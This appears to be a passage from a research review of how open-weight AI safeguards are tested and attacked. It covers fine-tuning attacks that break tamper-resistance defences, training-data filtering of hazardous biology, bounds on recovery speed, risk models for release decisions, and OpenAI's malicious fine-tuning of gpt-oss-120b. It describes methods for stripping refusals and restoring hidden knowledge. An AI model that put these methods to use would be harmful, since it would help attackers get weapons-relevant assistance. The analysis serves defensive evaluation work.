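The attack succeeded more consistently with a widely used training program than with the defence developers' own software. Changing how the learning rate rose and fell during training also made it more reliable. The team thinks this is because TAR seems to depend partly on the first few updates being so large that they damage the model, and common techniques for keeping training stable prevent that.

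Test scores also depended on how the questions were asked. The first released version of TAR scored about 25% on the biology test, no better than guessing. When the team put the same questions in the normal chat format and read the whole answer, the model scored above 45% without any fine-tuning. A second version fixed this but was oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

An average over many attacks can hide the ones that work, which are the ones an attacker would use. The original TAR tests included 28 attacks on the biology version, and 20 were variations of the same fine-tuning on the same data. LoRA largely broke the defence, as the developers had found, but it accounted for only two of the 28 results.

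Qi, Wei and colleagues also found that neither method had removed the information. Fine-tuning a RepNoise model on only 100 harmless examples largely restored its ability to answer harmful questions. A TAR model recovered much of its dangerous biology knowledge after training on ordinary biology text, which TAR's developers had meant it to retain. Some of that text might have helped the model work out answers, so the RepNoise result is stronger evidence that the knowledge was still there, but in both cases it seems to have been only hidden.

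Tamirisa and colleagues later revised their paper after finding two problems. The data that was supposed to be harmless contained dangerous material, which explained the weakness to chat-format questions, and a software fault had reused the same orderings of examples in training and testing. After correcting both, they reported that TAR was consistently resistant for 500 updates but that results varied at 1,000. An earlier version had claimed resistance for up to 5,000.

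### Longer and stronger attacks

Even a defence that passes a careful test may fail if the attacker keeps training the model. Zloczower and colleagues ran 72 longer attacks on six defences, each with three passes through 9,000 harmful examples, or 3,375 updates. They checked each model at 21 points, scoring the harmfulness of its responses to 1,000 new requests from 0 to 1.

Harmfulness rose in every run, by between 0.022 and 0.520, with an average of 0.372. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defences made almost no difference: the six defended models finished with harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. In most runs the rise came during the first pass through the data, as it did in the undefended model, which suggests that many of the defences did not delay the attack by much.

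VAA on a model called Zephyr was the main exception. The model's harmfulness rose slightly but did not exceed 0.069 at any learning rate, though a longer attack might still succeed. VAA also lowered Zephyr's general capability score from 0.664 to 0.425 before the attack.

VAA worked differently on other models, or not at all. At the highest learning rate, the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B with VAA rose to 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while its capability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255. This was a partial success for the defence, because the attacker got a more harmful but much less useful model. CTRAP, which is meant to cause this kind of collapse in capability, was less successful on Zephyr, where harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 and capability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501. On Llama-2 with Vaccine, the attack improved capability and raised harmfulness from 0.013 to 0.393.

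The researchers ran each combination only once, with one set of harmful data, so the individual figures are less certain than the overall pattern. They did not test any methods that try to remove harmful information. The results for RepNoise give little reason to expect those methods to do better, but others in the same family might.

Hossain and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by searching for better attack settings. They applied seven defences to three models. On two of the models, four defences left the harmfulness score within 0.04 of the undefended score. Two others reduced the Llama models' exam scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, yet malicious attacks still produced average harmfulness scores of at least 0.70. TAR reduced the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the others.

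### What a delay is worth

A safeguard can be useful even if it only delays an attacker. Qi, Wei and colleagues compare the problem to certifying safes, where a TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Those minutes help because an alarm may bring the police. Nobody interrupts a person who is fine-tuning a downloaded model at home, so a delay helps only if the attacker gives up or if other people use the time to prepare.

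The delay also has to be long compared with the number of updates attackers can run. Zloczower and colleagues cite Carlini and colleagues' remark that there are few realistic cases in which an attacker can run 100 steps but not 1,000. A defence that raises the number of updates needed from five to 500 may stop someone who gives up after one try, but anyone who can run 500 updates can probably run several thousand.

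People can also share the cost of removal, as they can with a universal jailbreak. Suppose a new defence raises the cost of removing the chemistry assistant's safeguards from $10 to $10,000. If one person pays and 1,000 others download the result, the average cost per person is again about $10. The defence may still delay the altered copy, and somebody has to be willing to pay for it, but once the copy is available to download, the original cost no longer provides any protection.

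The benefit of delaying an attacker is also limited. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that no attacker will spend a large fraction of the cost of pre-training, because they could then train their own model without safeguards. In practice, the most an attacker would spend is usually lower, since they can switch to a comparable open-weight model that has no such defence. Strong tamper resistance is therefore most valuable in a model that is clearly more capable than the alternatives, and it loses value as they catch up.

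Defences that fail against determined attackers may still prevent accidents. Hossain and colleagues tried a weaker attack, with at most 64 updates and only 2% harmful examples in the data. This is closer to what might happen if a company failed to clean its training data properly. Booster, with its settings tuned for this attack, reduced the harmfulness of the attacked Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. The improvement was smaller on the base version of Llama-3-8B, from 0.56 to 0.41.

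Such a defence could be particularly useful in a hosted fine-tuning service, where the company can limit the number of updates and screen out most harmful examples, leaving the defence less to withstand. The defence must also let customers do legitimate training, and there is some evidence that TAR does. Fine-tuning its biology version on economics texts raised the economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, while the dangerous biology score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

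Developers could state which attack a model withstands and for how long, much as manufacturers of safes do. For Qwen3-8B with the tuned version of Booster, they could report that harmfulness stayed at 0.07 after 64 updates with 2% harmful data. Customers would also need to know that harmfulness reached at least 0.82 under a full-strength LoRA attack.

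## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Removing a model's refusals helps an attacker only if the model has learned the information the attacker wants. Suppose the company behind the chemistry assistant builds three versions of it, none of which gives useful help with nerve agents. The refusing version has learned the chemistry but refuses to explain it. The unlearned version learned the chemistry in pre-training, and the company then trained the finished model to suppress it, a technique called unlearning. The ignorant version never learned the chemistry, because the company left the relevant documents out of the training data.

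A customer who asked about nerve agents would learn nothing useful from any of these versions of the model, though the version trained without this knowledge might give a confident wrong answer instead of refusing. The differences between the versions matter when someone fine-tunes the weights.

Unlearning usually works by changing a model's internal activity. RMU, a common method, trains the model so that its activity resembles a random pattern on dangerous text but stays much the same on other text. Circuit breaking pushes the activity on dangerous text away from its original pattern. Both methods start with a model that already has the knowledge, and the retests of RepNoise and TAR suggested that this kind of training tends to hide knowledge rather than erase it.

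### Why ignorance should cost more to undo

Training a model to comply with a few harmful requests makes it comply with many others, but factual knowledge does not generalize this way. A model that learns the temperature for one reaction learns little about the ingredients of another, so an attacker who wants to restore the missing knowledge has to supply text that covers most of it.

The attacker also has to find that text and judge whether it is accurate. Someone who can do this may already understand much of what they wanted the model to explain. But a model that has learned a lot of ordinary chemistry might need very little extra text to fill the gap, so only experiments can show how much harder the missing knowledge makes the attack.

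### Training models without hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from AISI, the University of Oxford and the research group EleutherAI trained models from scratch with and without documents on hazardous biology in the training data. The models had 6.9 billion weights, while other open studies of filtering at the time used models with fewer than 2 billion. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, and the last 50 billion included a larger share of scientific papers and worked instructions.

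The filtering had three steps:

1. A language model read 15,231 papers on hazardous biology and listed scientific terms that rarely occur in ordinary text. The team dropped terms that were also common in general biology papers, which left 6,178.
2. Software searched every training document for these terms and kept those with fewer than two, which was more than 90% of them.
3. For the "strong filter", the team discarded all the other documents. For the "weak filter", a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored those it considered harmless.

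Even the most expensive version, which used the classifier throughout, added only 0.83% to the computing needed for training.

The team measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but cover subjects close to biological weapons. A model can score 46% on the test by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore removed 405 questions that three other language models had all answered correctly from the answer options alone. They also ran a second test in which the model rated each answer separately and so could not compare the options.

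| | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, answers rated separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Filtering hardly changed general ability, measured as the average of four standard tests of academic knowledge, common sense and reading. Biology scores fell to about the level of guessing when the models rated answers separately, but stayed well above it in the multiple-choice test. The unfiltered model had limited biology knowledge to begin with. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta, scored 64.6% on the same multiple-choice questions, so filtering would have to remove considerably more from a stronger model.

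### How much fine-tuning the filtered models resisted

The attack made two passes through 24,453 papers on hazardous biology, or 305 million tokens in about 10,000 updates. This favoured the attacker, because the collection included papers used to write the questions in WMDP-Bio. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models substantially resisted the whole attack, which they put at more than ten times what defences added after training could withstand.

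Those other defences were circuit breaking, alone and combined with training against simulated disturbances of the model's internal activity. Before fine-tuning, they were about as good as filtering, and slightly better on the multiple-choice test. But fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly disabled them, while leaving the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. A company that adapts a filtered model to its own documents is therefore much less likely to restore the dangerous knowledge by accident than one that adapts a model protected by those other defences.

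The team left out TAR, which they considered expensive and delicate, so the comparison covers only one family of competing methods. Attacks on the filtered model's internal activity were surprisingly effective in the multiple-choice test, though not when the model rated answers separately. Combining filtering with circuit breaking helped against these attacks.

The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors and used 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not much. They think good data would be harder to obtain than computing power, since the WMDP questions and papers cost more than $200,000 to produce and a truly dangerous collection might need rarer expertise. But once one person has produced such a collection, others can use it or the model trained on it.

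### Supplying the missing knowledge

An attacker may be able to supply the missing knowledge in the prompt instead of restoring it to the model. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. A chemistry assistant trained without information on nerve agents could likewise explain a paper about them that a user pasted in or a search tool found.

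Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search tool could read the results without the model, which limits how much the model helps. That argument is convincing for someone who only needs to look up a fact, but less so for a novice who has found the right paper and cannot understand it.

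Filtering also does little about behaviour that needs no special knowledge. Leaving out fraud advice, for instance, might not stop a model from writing a persuasive lie. The team tested two smaller models from other researchers, one of which was trained without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than its unfiltered counterpart, and was more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of compliance.

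Adding false information did not help either. The team mixed deliberately wrong biology papers into the last stage of training, and the models' scores rose in several tests. They suspect the papers taught the models enough biological language to exploit shortcuts in the questions. That possibility is a reason to be cautious about small changes in WMDP-Bio scores generally.

### Filtering in medicine

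Two later studies used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and found a smaller advantage for ordinary filtering. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights to compare removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model did.

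For the largest model, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, while undoing the removal of individual words took 13 times as many. Document filtering was probably easier to undo because it keeps documents on other subjects, which contain a good deal of incidental medical information.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used the same measure on models with up to about a billion weights. Its method adds a kind of unlearning to pre-training itself. After every 50 ordinary updates on filtered data, one update makes the model worse at predicting medical text. The table gives results for the largest model. The first three columns show how much the model's error in predicting correct exam answers rose compared with an unfiltered model.

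| | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects | Tokens needed to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | 100,000 |
| Removing words and phrases | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 | 230,000 |
| Removing documents, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 | 150,000 |
| Removing documents, with DETER | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 | 2,090,000 |

An attacker could therefore undo document filtering with about as much text as a novel contains. The filtered biology models had resisted roughly 3,000 times as much, but the two figures measure different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by picking up their vocabulary and style, without learning enough medicine to answer questions. The models were also much smaller. Still, DETER multiplied the training an attacker needed by 20, and that was only 0.01% as many tokens as the original training, so Glarou and Jaggi claim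 only to have made the attack harder.

### Effects on legitimate research

Filters remove useful material along with the dangerous. In a test on scientific papers and web pages, the word list in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the documents on hazardous biology, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on that subject. Its terms include "bioinformatics", "memory B cells" and "inactivated vaccine". The classifier reduces such mistakes, so a model trained with the weak filter did slightly better on general knowledge than one trained with the strong filter.

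The unintended damage from filtering falls mostly on neighbouring subjects. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, removing medical documents raised the error in biology about a third as much as in medicine, and barely changed it in other subjects. Rathi and Radford also found slightly lower biology scores and no effect on more distant subjects. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* would probably score worse on the paper's general tests if those tests contained more virology.

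*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports the effects of removing viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. The models became worse at tasks involving viral proteins but not at other tasks, and restoring the lost ability took more resources in larger models. Knowledge of viral proteins is also useful to people who design vaccines, who would presumably want an unfiltered model.

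All these results come from exams and prediction tests, which are only a rough guide to whether a working virologist would miss the knowledge. Researchers can also paste the papers they need into the prompt, just as attackers can. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer of a hosted model could connect it to a restricted library only for trusted users. The developer of an open-weight model has no similar way to give the virologist access while denying it to an attacker.

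Filtering doesn't have to make a model harder to control. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions. The model with medical words and phrases filtered out of its training data refused these questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. But the model with medical documents filtered out refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones.

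### Whether missing information guarantees slow recovery

A developer might hope to prove that a filtered model is resistant by showing that the dangerous information is absent. Rosati and colleagues, in the paper that defined the hitting time, argue that no such proof can work by itself. They measure information as mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

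I(D; Θ) = H(D) − H(D | Θ)

D is the set of excluded documents, Θ is the model's weights, H(D) is the uncertainty about the documents, and H(D | Θ) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has the weights. If the documents were not used in training and are statistically independent of everything that was, having the weights does not reduce the uncertainty about them, so I is zero.

The argument turns on the fact that different sets of weights can produce identical outputs for every input. Such models contain the same information but can respond very differently to further training. A guarantee that looks only at the information has to promise the same minimum number of updates for all of them, so it cannot promise more than the fastest one needs:

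B(I) ≤ min { τ(θ′; A) : θ′ ∈ 𝒪(θ) }

B(I) is the promised minimum, 𝒪(θ) is the set of weights with the same outputs and information as the released weights θ, and τ(θ′; A) is the hitting time of attack A starting from θ′.

The fastest hitting time can be as short as one training update. For example, a model with one weight, a, might receive an input x of either 1 or −1 and predict ax, where the correct answer is always x. At release a is 0, so the model always predicts 0 and its output contains no information about the answer. Its loss is ½(a − 1)², which has a slope of −1 at a = 0, so one update with a step size of 1 moves a to 1 and makes every prediction correct. One update is enough because the input already contains the answer.

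Real models resemble this one to the extent that general training prepares them for the missing subject. In a small experiment on sorting news articles, researchers took a pretrained model that they had not taught the target categories, and it learned them in about 75 updates, while a model with random weights had not learned them after 1,000.

### The experiment on the Deep Ignorance models

Rosati and colleagues then tested the unfiltered and strongly filtered models from *Deep Ignorance*. They made a change to the weights that took little compute and did not alter the outputs, before fine-tuning the models on 1,172 WMDP-Bio questions in 293 updates. They held out another 100 questions to test whether the models had learned anything beyond the questions in the attack. The table gives averages over three runs.

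| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Updates to reach 60% in training (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original weights | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, original weights | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, changed to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, changed to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

After the change, the filtered model matched the unfiltered one on the training questions. The bottom row shows that the unfiltered model, from which nobody had removed anything, became slower to attack than the original filtered model. Slow recovery is therefore poor evidence that knowledge is missing.

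The researchers go further and write that filtering "may have little to no tamper-resistance effect" once one allows for such changes. The held-out results give this much weaker support, since the change closed only about three-fifths of the original 14.7-point gap and left the filtered model 6 points behind. Both the gain from the change and the remaining gap are uncertain. A score of 54% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 5 points. All three runs used the same questions and varied only the order of the training examples, so they cannot show how much the result depends on which questions the team held back.

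The comparison was also uneven, because the team sped up the filtered model but never tried to speed up the unfiltered one. Attackers would use the fastest version of either, and the gap might reopen if both were sped up.

Some of the improvement may also come from better guessing, because Rosati and colleagues used all the WMDP-Bio questions, including those that other models could answer without reading them. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the full set, about the same as the original filtered model after the attack.

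Every run used the same simple training algorithm at one learning rate, for 293 updates on quiz questions. The original study used up to 10,000 updates on scientific papers, and the new experiment does not show what the change would do in that setting. The researchers limit their conclusion to these runs and say that filtering can still be useful. *Deep Ignorance* warned that other attacks would probably work better than the ones it tried. The mathematical argument does not depend on the experiment and is enough to rule out a guarantee based on information alone.

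The same objection applies to unlearning. In a very small language model that had unlearned two categories of news, the same kind of change cut the number of updates needed for recovery from 280 to 25. This was a single run, but the effect was far larger than in the filtered biology model.

### What a guarantee would have to bound

To guarantee slow recovery, a developer would need to limit how much progress any allowed attack can make at each update. Suppose the harmful loss is L₀ at release, the attack succeeds when the loss falls to ε, and no update can reduce it by more than Δ. Then:

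τ ≥ (L₀ − ε) / Δ

If L₀ is 3, ε is 1 and Δ is 0.001, an attacker needs at least 2,000 updates. Establishing Δ is difficult. The limit has to hold for every training method the attacker might use and at every point in training, since a model that learns slowly at first may speed up later. It also has to hold after any change the attacker makes to the weights beforehand. Rosati and colleagues derive only the opposite kind of bound: conditions under which an attack is sure to succeed within a certain number of updates.

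Even a valid bound on Δ would not cover knowledge supplied in the prompt. An attacker with the right papers could fine-tune the filtered chemistry assistant just enough to make it comply, then put the papers in the prompt. To cover that case, the developer would have to count an attack as successful if it gets harmful help using any documents the attacker can find, and nobody can list those documents in advance. A developer that wants to know how well a filtered model resists attack still has to run the strongest attacks it can before releasing the weights.

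## From a robustness test to a decision about release

Suppose a red team needs six hours to bypass the chemistry assistant's safeguards, about as long as AISI's experts needed with GPT-5.5. The company cannot tell from that figure alone whether to release the assistant. If the six hours produce a universal jailbreak and the attacker plans to spend six months on a weapon, bypassing the safeguards takes less than 1% of the attacker's time. But if the attacker has 100 questions and needs six hours to bypass the safeguards for each one, the bypasses take 600 hours, or nearly four months of full-time work, and most people would do better with a textbook. The company also needs to know how much the assistant helps someone who gets through, and how many people would try.

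### AISI's five steps

The AI Security Institute recommends five steps for evaluating safeguards against misuse. The company behind the chemistry assistant might follow them like this:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve and whom they must stop. The company's usage policy forbids customers to make chemical weapons. The company turns this into a requirement that the safeguards prevent anyone without laboratory training from getting a usable synthesis route.
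2. List the safeguards. These include system safeguards, which stop users from getting harmful help, access safeguards, which keep attackers out altogether, and maintenance safeguards, which keep the others effective. The company lists its classifiers, its identity checks and its promise to patch reported jailbreaks within a day.
3. Gather evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, partly from third parties. The company hires an outside red team and records how many weapons questions it gets answered, and in how many hours.
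4. Plan to test again. The company schedules a new test every three months, and another whenever someone publishes a new kind of jailbreak.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough. The company writes out its argument, asks an outside reviewer to criticise it and publishes a version without the details that would help attackers.

A company could follow all five steps and still not know how many hours are enough. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* treats this as the main remaining problem, because developers need a measure of how well safeguards work and a threshold on that measure for each level of risk. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, also finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective. It recommends that developers report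 results for each major version of a service, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.

### An example safety case

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between AISI and researchers at Redwood Research, MATS and MIT, describes one way to set a threshold. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated use. The paper's example is for an imaginary developer whose hosted assistant could, without safeguards, help novices cause large-scale harm. The developer must show that the expected harm from releasing the assistant stays below a threshold, T. A novice is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt to cause harm counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

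The developer first asks specialists to write a set of harmful requests that covers the help a novice would need. If there are too many routes to harm for one set to cover, the developer can choose tasks that are especially easy to disguise as innocent. People who cannot get help with those tasks probably cannot get help with the others.

A red team then tries to get the requests answered, in any order and with any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as an answer from the model without safeguards. The results give an evasion cost curve for each tester, which plots requests fulfilled against hours of effort. The curve stays flat for a long time and then rises steeply if the tester finds a universal jailbreak, but climbs slowly and steadily if the tester relies on narrow ones.

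The curves are useful only if the testers are at least as capable as the novices they represent. Clymer and colleagues want the developer to hire people with a record of evading safeguards, pay them for success and make sure they own no shares in the company. Testers may also search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, as a real attacker would.

Testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks, so the developer doesn't enforce bans in the main test. Instead, it tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A separate team estimates the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. Experts adjust this estimate for illegal methods that the testers cannot use.

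Patching needs a different correction. The imaginary developer patches known jailbreaks every 24 hours. In that time, a novice with a universal jailbreak may be able to use only a few answers, since the rest of the work happens in a laboratory, but a tester could get through the whole set of requests. During the test, the developer therefore patches after 24 hours or three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first. If testers rarely find jailbreaks, the developer can give variations of one jailbreak to several testers to estimate the effect of patching more reliably.

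### From evasion time to risk

To turn evasion time into risk, the developer needs two more kinds of estimate from experts. A time-cost curve gives a novice's chance of success after a given amount of time. The experts draw one curve for a world without the assistant and another for a world with an unprotected version of it. A willingness-to-pay distribution describes how much time different attackers would spend before giving up. The yearly risk is then:

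R(A) = aD ∫ p_A(t) f(t) dt

- A is the situation: no assistant, an unprotected assistant or a protected one.
- a is the expected number of attempts per year.
- D is the expected damage from a successful attempt.
- p_A(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t, from the time-cost curve.
- f(t) is the willingness-to-pay distribution.

The developer gets the curve for the protected assistant by shifting the curve for the unprotected one:

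p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Here r is a number of harmful requests, Q is how many of them a novice makes per month with an unprotected assistant, and E(r) is the time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests, taken from the red team's curves. Suppose a novice would have a 4% chance of success after three months with the unprotected assistant. If evading the safeguards for the same requests takes a month, the novice reaches 4% after four months.

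In this model, uplift is the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk with no assistant. Subtracting the risk that exists anyway matters because some attackers would succeed without AI, and stronger safeguards cannot prevent those attacks.

### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people a year would try to make a chemical weapon, and each would need one month to get around a chemistry assistant's safeguards.

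| Time the attacker will spend | Attackers | Chance without AI | Chance with unprotected assistant | Chance with protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 800 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Three months | 150 | 1% | 4% | 2.5% |
| Six months | 50 | 4% | 10% | 8% |
| Expected successes | | 3.5 | 19 | 7.75 |

The unprotected assistant adds 15.5 expected successes (19 − 3.5), and the protected one adds 4.25 (7.75 − 3.5). If the company had set its threshold at five extra successes a year, it could release the assistant with safeguards but not without them.

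Safeguards prevent 11.25 successes, 8 of which would have come from people willing to spend only one month. These people use up the month evading the safeguards and have no time left to work on the weapon. Safeguards have much less effect on the 50 most patient attackers, whose chance of success falls only from 10% to 8%.

If a universal jailbreak took each attacker six hours to find instead of a month, uplift would be about 15.1, assuming 160 working hours in a month and steady progress in between. That is almost the same as with no safeguards. The company would have to make evasion take weeks to change the outcome much.

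Now suppose one attacker spends the month, finds a universal jailbreak and posts it online. Evasion time for everyone else falls to almost nothing, expected successes return to 19 and uplift to 15.5. The red team correctly measured the evasion time as one month, but nearly all the attackers can skip it.

These are yearly figures for a jailbreak that keeps working, so the damage depends on how soon the company responds. The safety case's hypothetical developer keeps testing after release and promises to act within a month of learning that risk is heading above the threshold T, by restricting access if necessary. To check whether a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices need time to make use of the help.

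### The assumptions

The uplift model depends on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some are false but argue that a developer can make all of them cautious.

1. Novices cannot cause large-scale harm with less than two weeks' work.
2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and attempts are spread evenly over the year.
3. Attempts are independent of one another.
4. The assistant affects risk only through the time that an attempt takes.
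5. Attackers ask a protected assistant for the same things, in the same order, as they would ask an unprotected one.
6. Attackers want a fixed number of answers per day and gain little from more.

The wider argument also requires that the test requests resemble real ones, that the model behaves in tests as it does in use, and that the company keeps the safeguards switched on.

The fixed number of attempts is probably the weakest of the six. An assistant that makes a weapon seem feasible may tempt people who would otherwise never have tried. If twice as many people tried once the protected chemistry assistant was available, expected successes would rise from 7.75 to 15.5, and uplift from 4.25 to 12. Most of the safeguards' benefit would be lost even if jailbreaking got no faster.

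The assumption that attackers act independently is also doubtful, since they share jailbreaks. It is doubtful too that they gain little from extra answers, because someone with a working jailbreak could save a month's worth of answers in an afternoon.

The model can also overstate how much safeguards help. If evasion took four months, the three-month attackers would have no chance of success and the six-month attackers would have a 2.5% chance. The expected number of successes would be 1.25, compared with 3.5 without AI, which implies that releasing the assistant would prevent attacks. Some attackers might waste time trying to evade the safeguards, but others would give up on the assistant and work without it. A cautious developer should therefore assume that each group does at least as well as it would without AI.

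The model's inputs may be even less reliable than its assumptions. Nobody has good data on how many people would try to make a chemical weapon or how long they would persist, so the developer has to rely on expert judgement. In the worked example, if 50 of the 800 one-month attackers spent six months instead, uplift would rise from 4.25 to 6.25 and the assistant would fail the company's test. Clymer and colleagues call this "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

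Such a model is still better than a number of hours alone. A company that releases an assistant because six hours "seems long enough" is also guessing how many attackers there are and how patient they are, but nobody can check guesses it has not written down. With a model, a critic can dispute one estimate and see whether the decision changes.

The method works best for slow projects such as making a weapon in a laboratory. Clymer and colleagues leave open how to handle harm that takes only a few requests, because a developer could not respond in time. A criminal who needs one working attack on a company's network might finish within a day of finding a jailbreak. The six-hour result for GPT-5.5 concerned cyberattacks, so it is the kind of result that would be hardest to interpret with this method.

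### Assuming that the safeguards are gone

Developers of open-weight models can skip most of this calculation. A cautious developer assumes that someone will remove the refusals and sets the evasion time, E(r), to zero. The protected and unprotected curves are then the same, so the developer only has to assess how much the altered model can help an attacker. If it would help too little to matter, the developer can make an inability case, which argues that the model would be safe enough even with no safeguards.

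OpenAI took this approach before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, a method they called malicious fine-tuning. Until then, developers of open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests.

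The researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They trained the model using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods. Rewarding compliance brought refusals close to zero with little loss of capability. They also trained the model to try to improve its skill in biology, where it had access to a web browser, and in cybersecurity, where it had access to a computer terminal.

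OpenAI compared the results with its High threshold, the level at which it requires stronger safeguards. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also compared the altered model with its o3 model, which it had judged to be below High, and with PhD biologists. The expert scores in the table come from the study and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

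| Biology test | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions about biological threats | About 20% | Above |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the group's most common answers | Between the two |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median) | Below |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% for a strong individual | Below |

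The altered model scored one point higher than o3 on practical knowledge and lower on the other three tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran further tests in which the two models had similar average scores. In cybersecurity, extra training made little difference, partly because the original model had never refused those tasks. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

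Repeated attempts might make up for some of that weakness. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the altered model would need 367 tries per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. Someone searching public code for flaws could tolerate that many failures, but on a live system the failed attempts would probably expose the attacker.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either subject. OpenAI also considered marginal risk, meaning how much the release would add to what other open-weight models already offered. It found that at least one existing model came close to gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. OpenAI had not fine-tuned those other models for harm, so it probably overstated the difference between them and gpt-oss.

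Marginal risk alone is a poor basis for a release decision. Two of the comparison models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss and made it look less significant, although gpt-oss itself had not changed. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level of risk even if each adds little to the one before, so they want developers to consider absolute risk too.

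### Objections to a developer testing itself

OpenAI designed the test, chose the threshold, judged the result and wanted to release the model. But it asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, for criticism. These reviewers made 22 recommendations and marked 12 of them as urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the urgent ones.

METR (2025) described the limits of its review. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. It did not ask METR whether to release the weights, or what might happen if someone with more resources than the assumed attacker improved the model. For example, a biology start-up might retrain the model extensively for legitimate work and publish the result, which others could then misuse.

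METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to differences between the published study and an earlier draft, which the company considered confidential. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, as they have to trust OpenAI on other parts of the process.

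OpenAI counted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted. METR's table adds up to 8, because METR considered a request for clear criteria for High capability only partly met. OpenAI told METR that it had set biology thresholds in advance, but did not share the thresholds or the reasons for them.

The missing thresholds are the most serious problem. METR notes that o3 already exceeded the expert scores on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and fell short only at finding errors in published procedures. The judgement that the altered gpt-oss was below High therefore seems to depend heavily on laboratory troubleshooting. Outsiders cannot tell how much better at troubleshooting the model would have had to be for OpenAI to decide against the release.

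"Worst case" is also too strong, since other attackers might do better. Wallace and colleagues say they may have underestimated the danger because their training data were limited, their software tools were simple, and they did not try to restore the material that OpenAI had filtered out of pre-training. Attackers can also combine the weights with better tools that appear years later.

Few outsiders could have run a stronger test than OpenAI, which had better training methods and more experience with the model than almost any attacker. Anyone with enough money can now repeat the experiment on the published weights, which is impossible with most hosted models. If an independent team found a much more dangerous version, it would show that OpenAI had been wrong, but too late to recall the model. It would be better to give outside testers the weights and the thresholds before release, with enough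 time to use them and the freedom to publish their findings.

### Later open-weight releases

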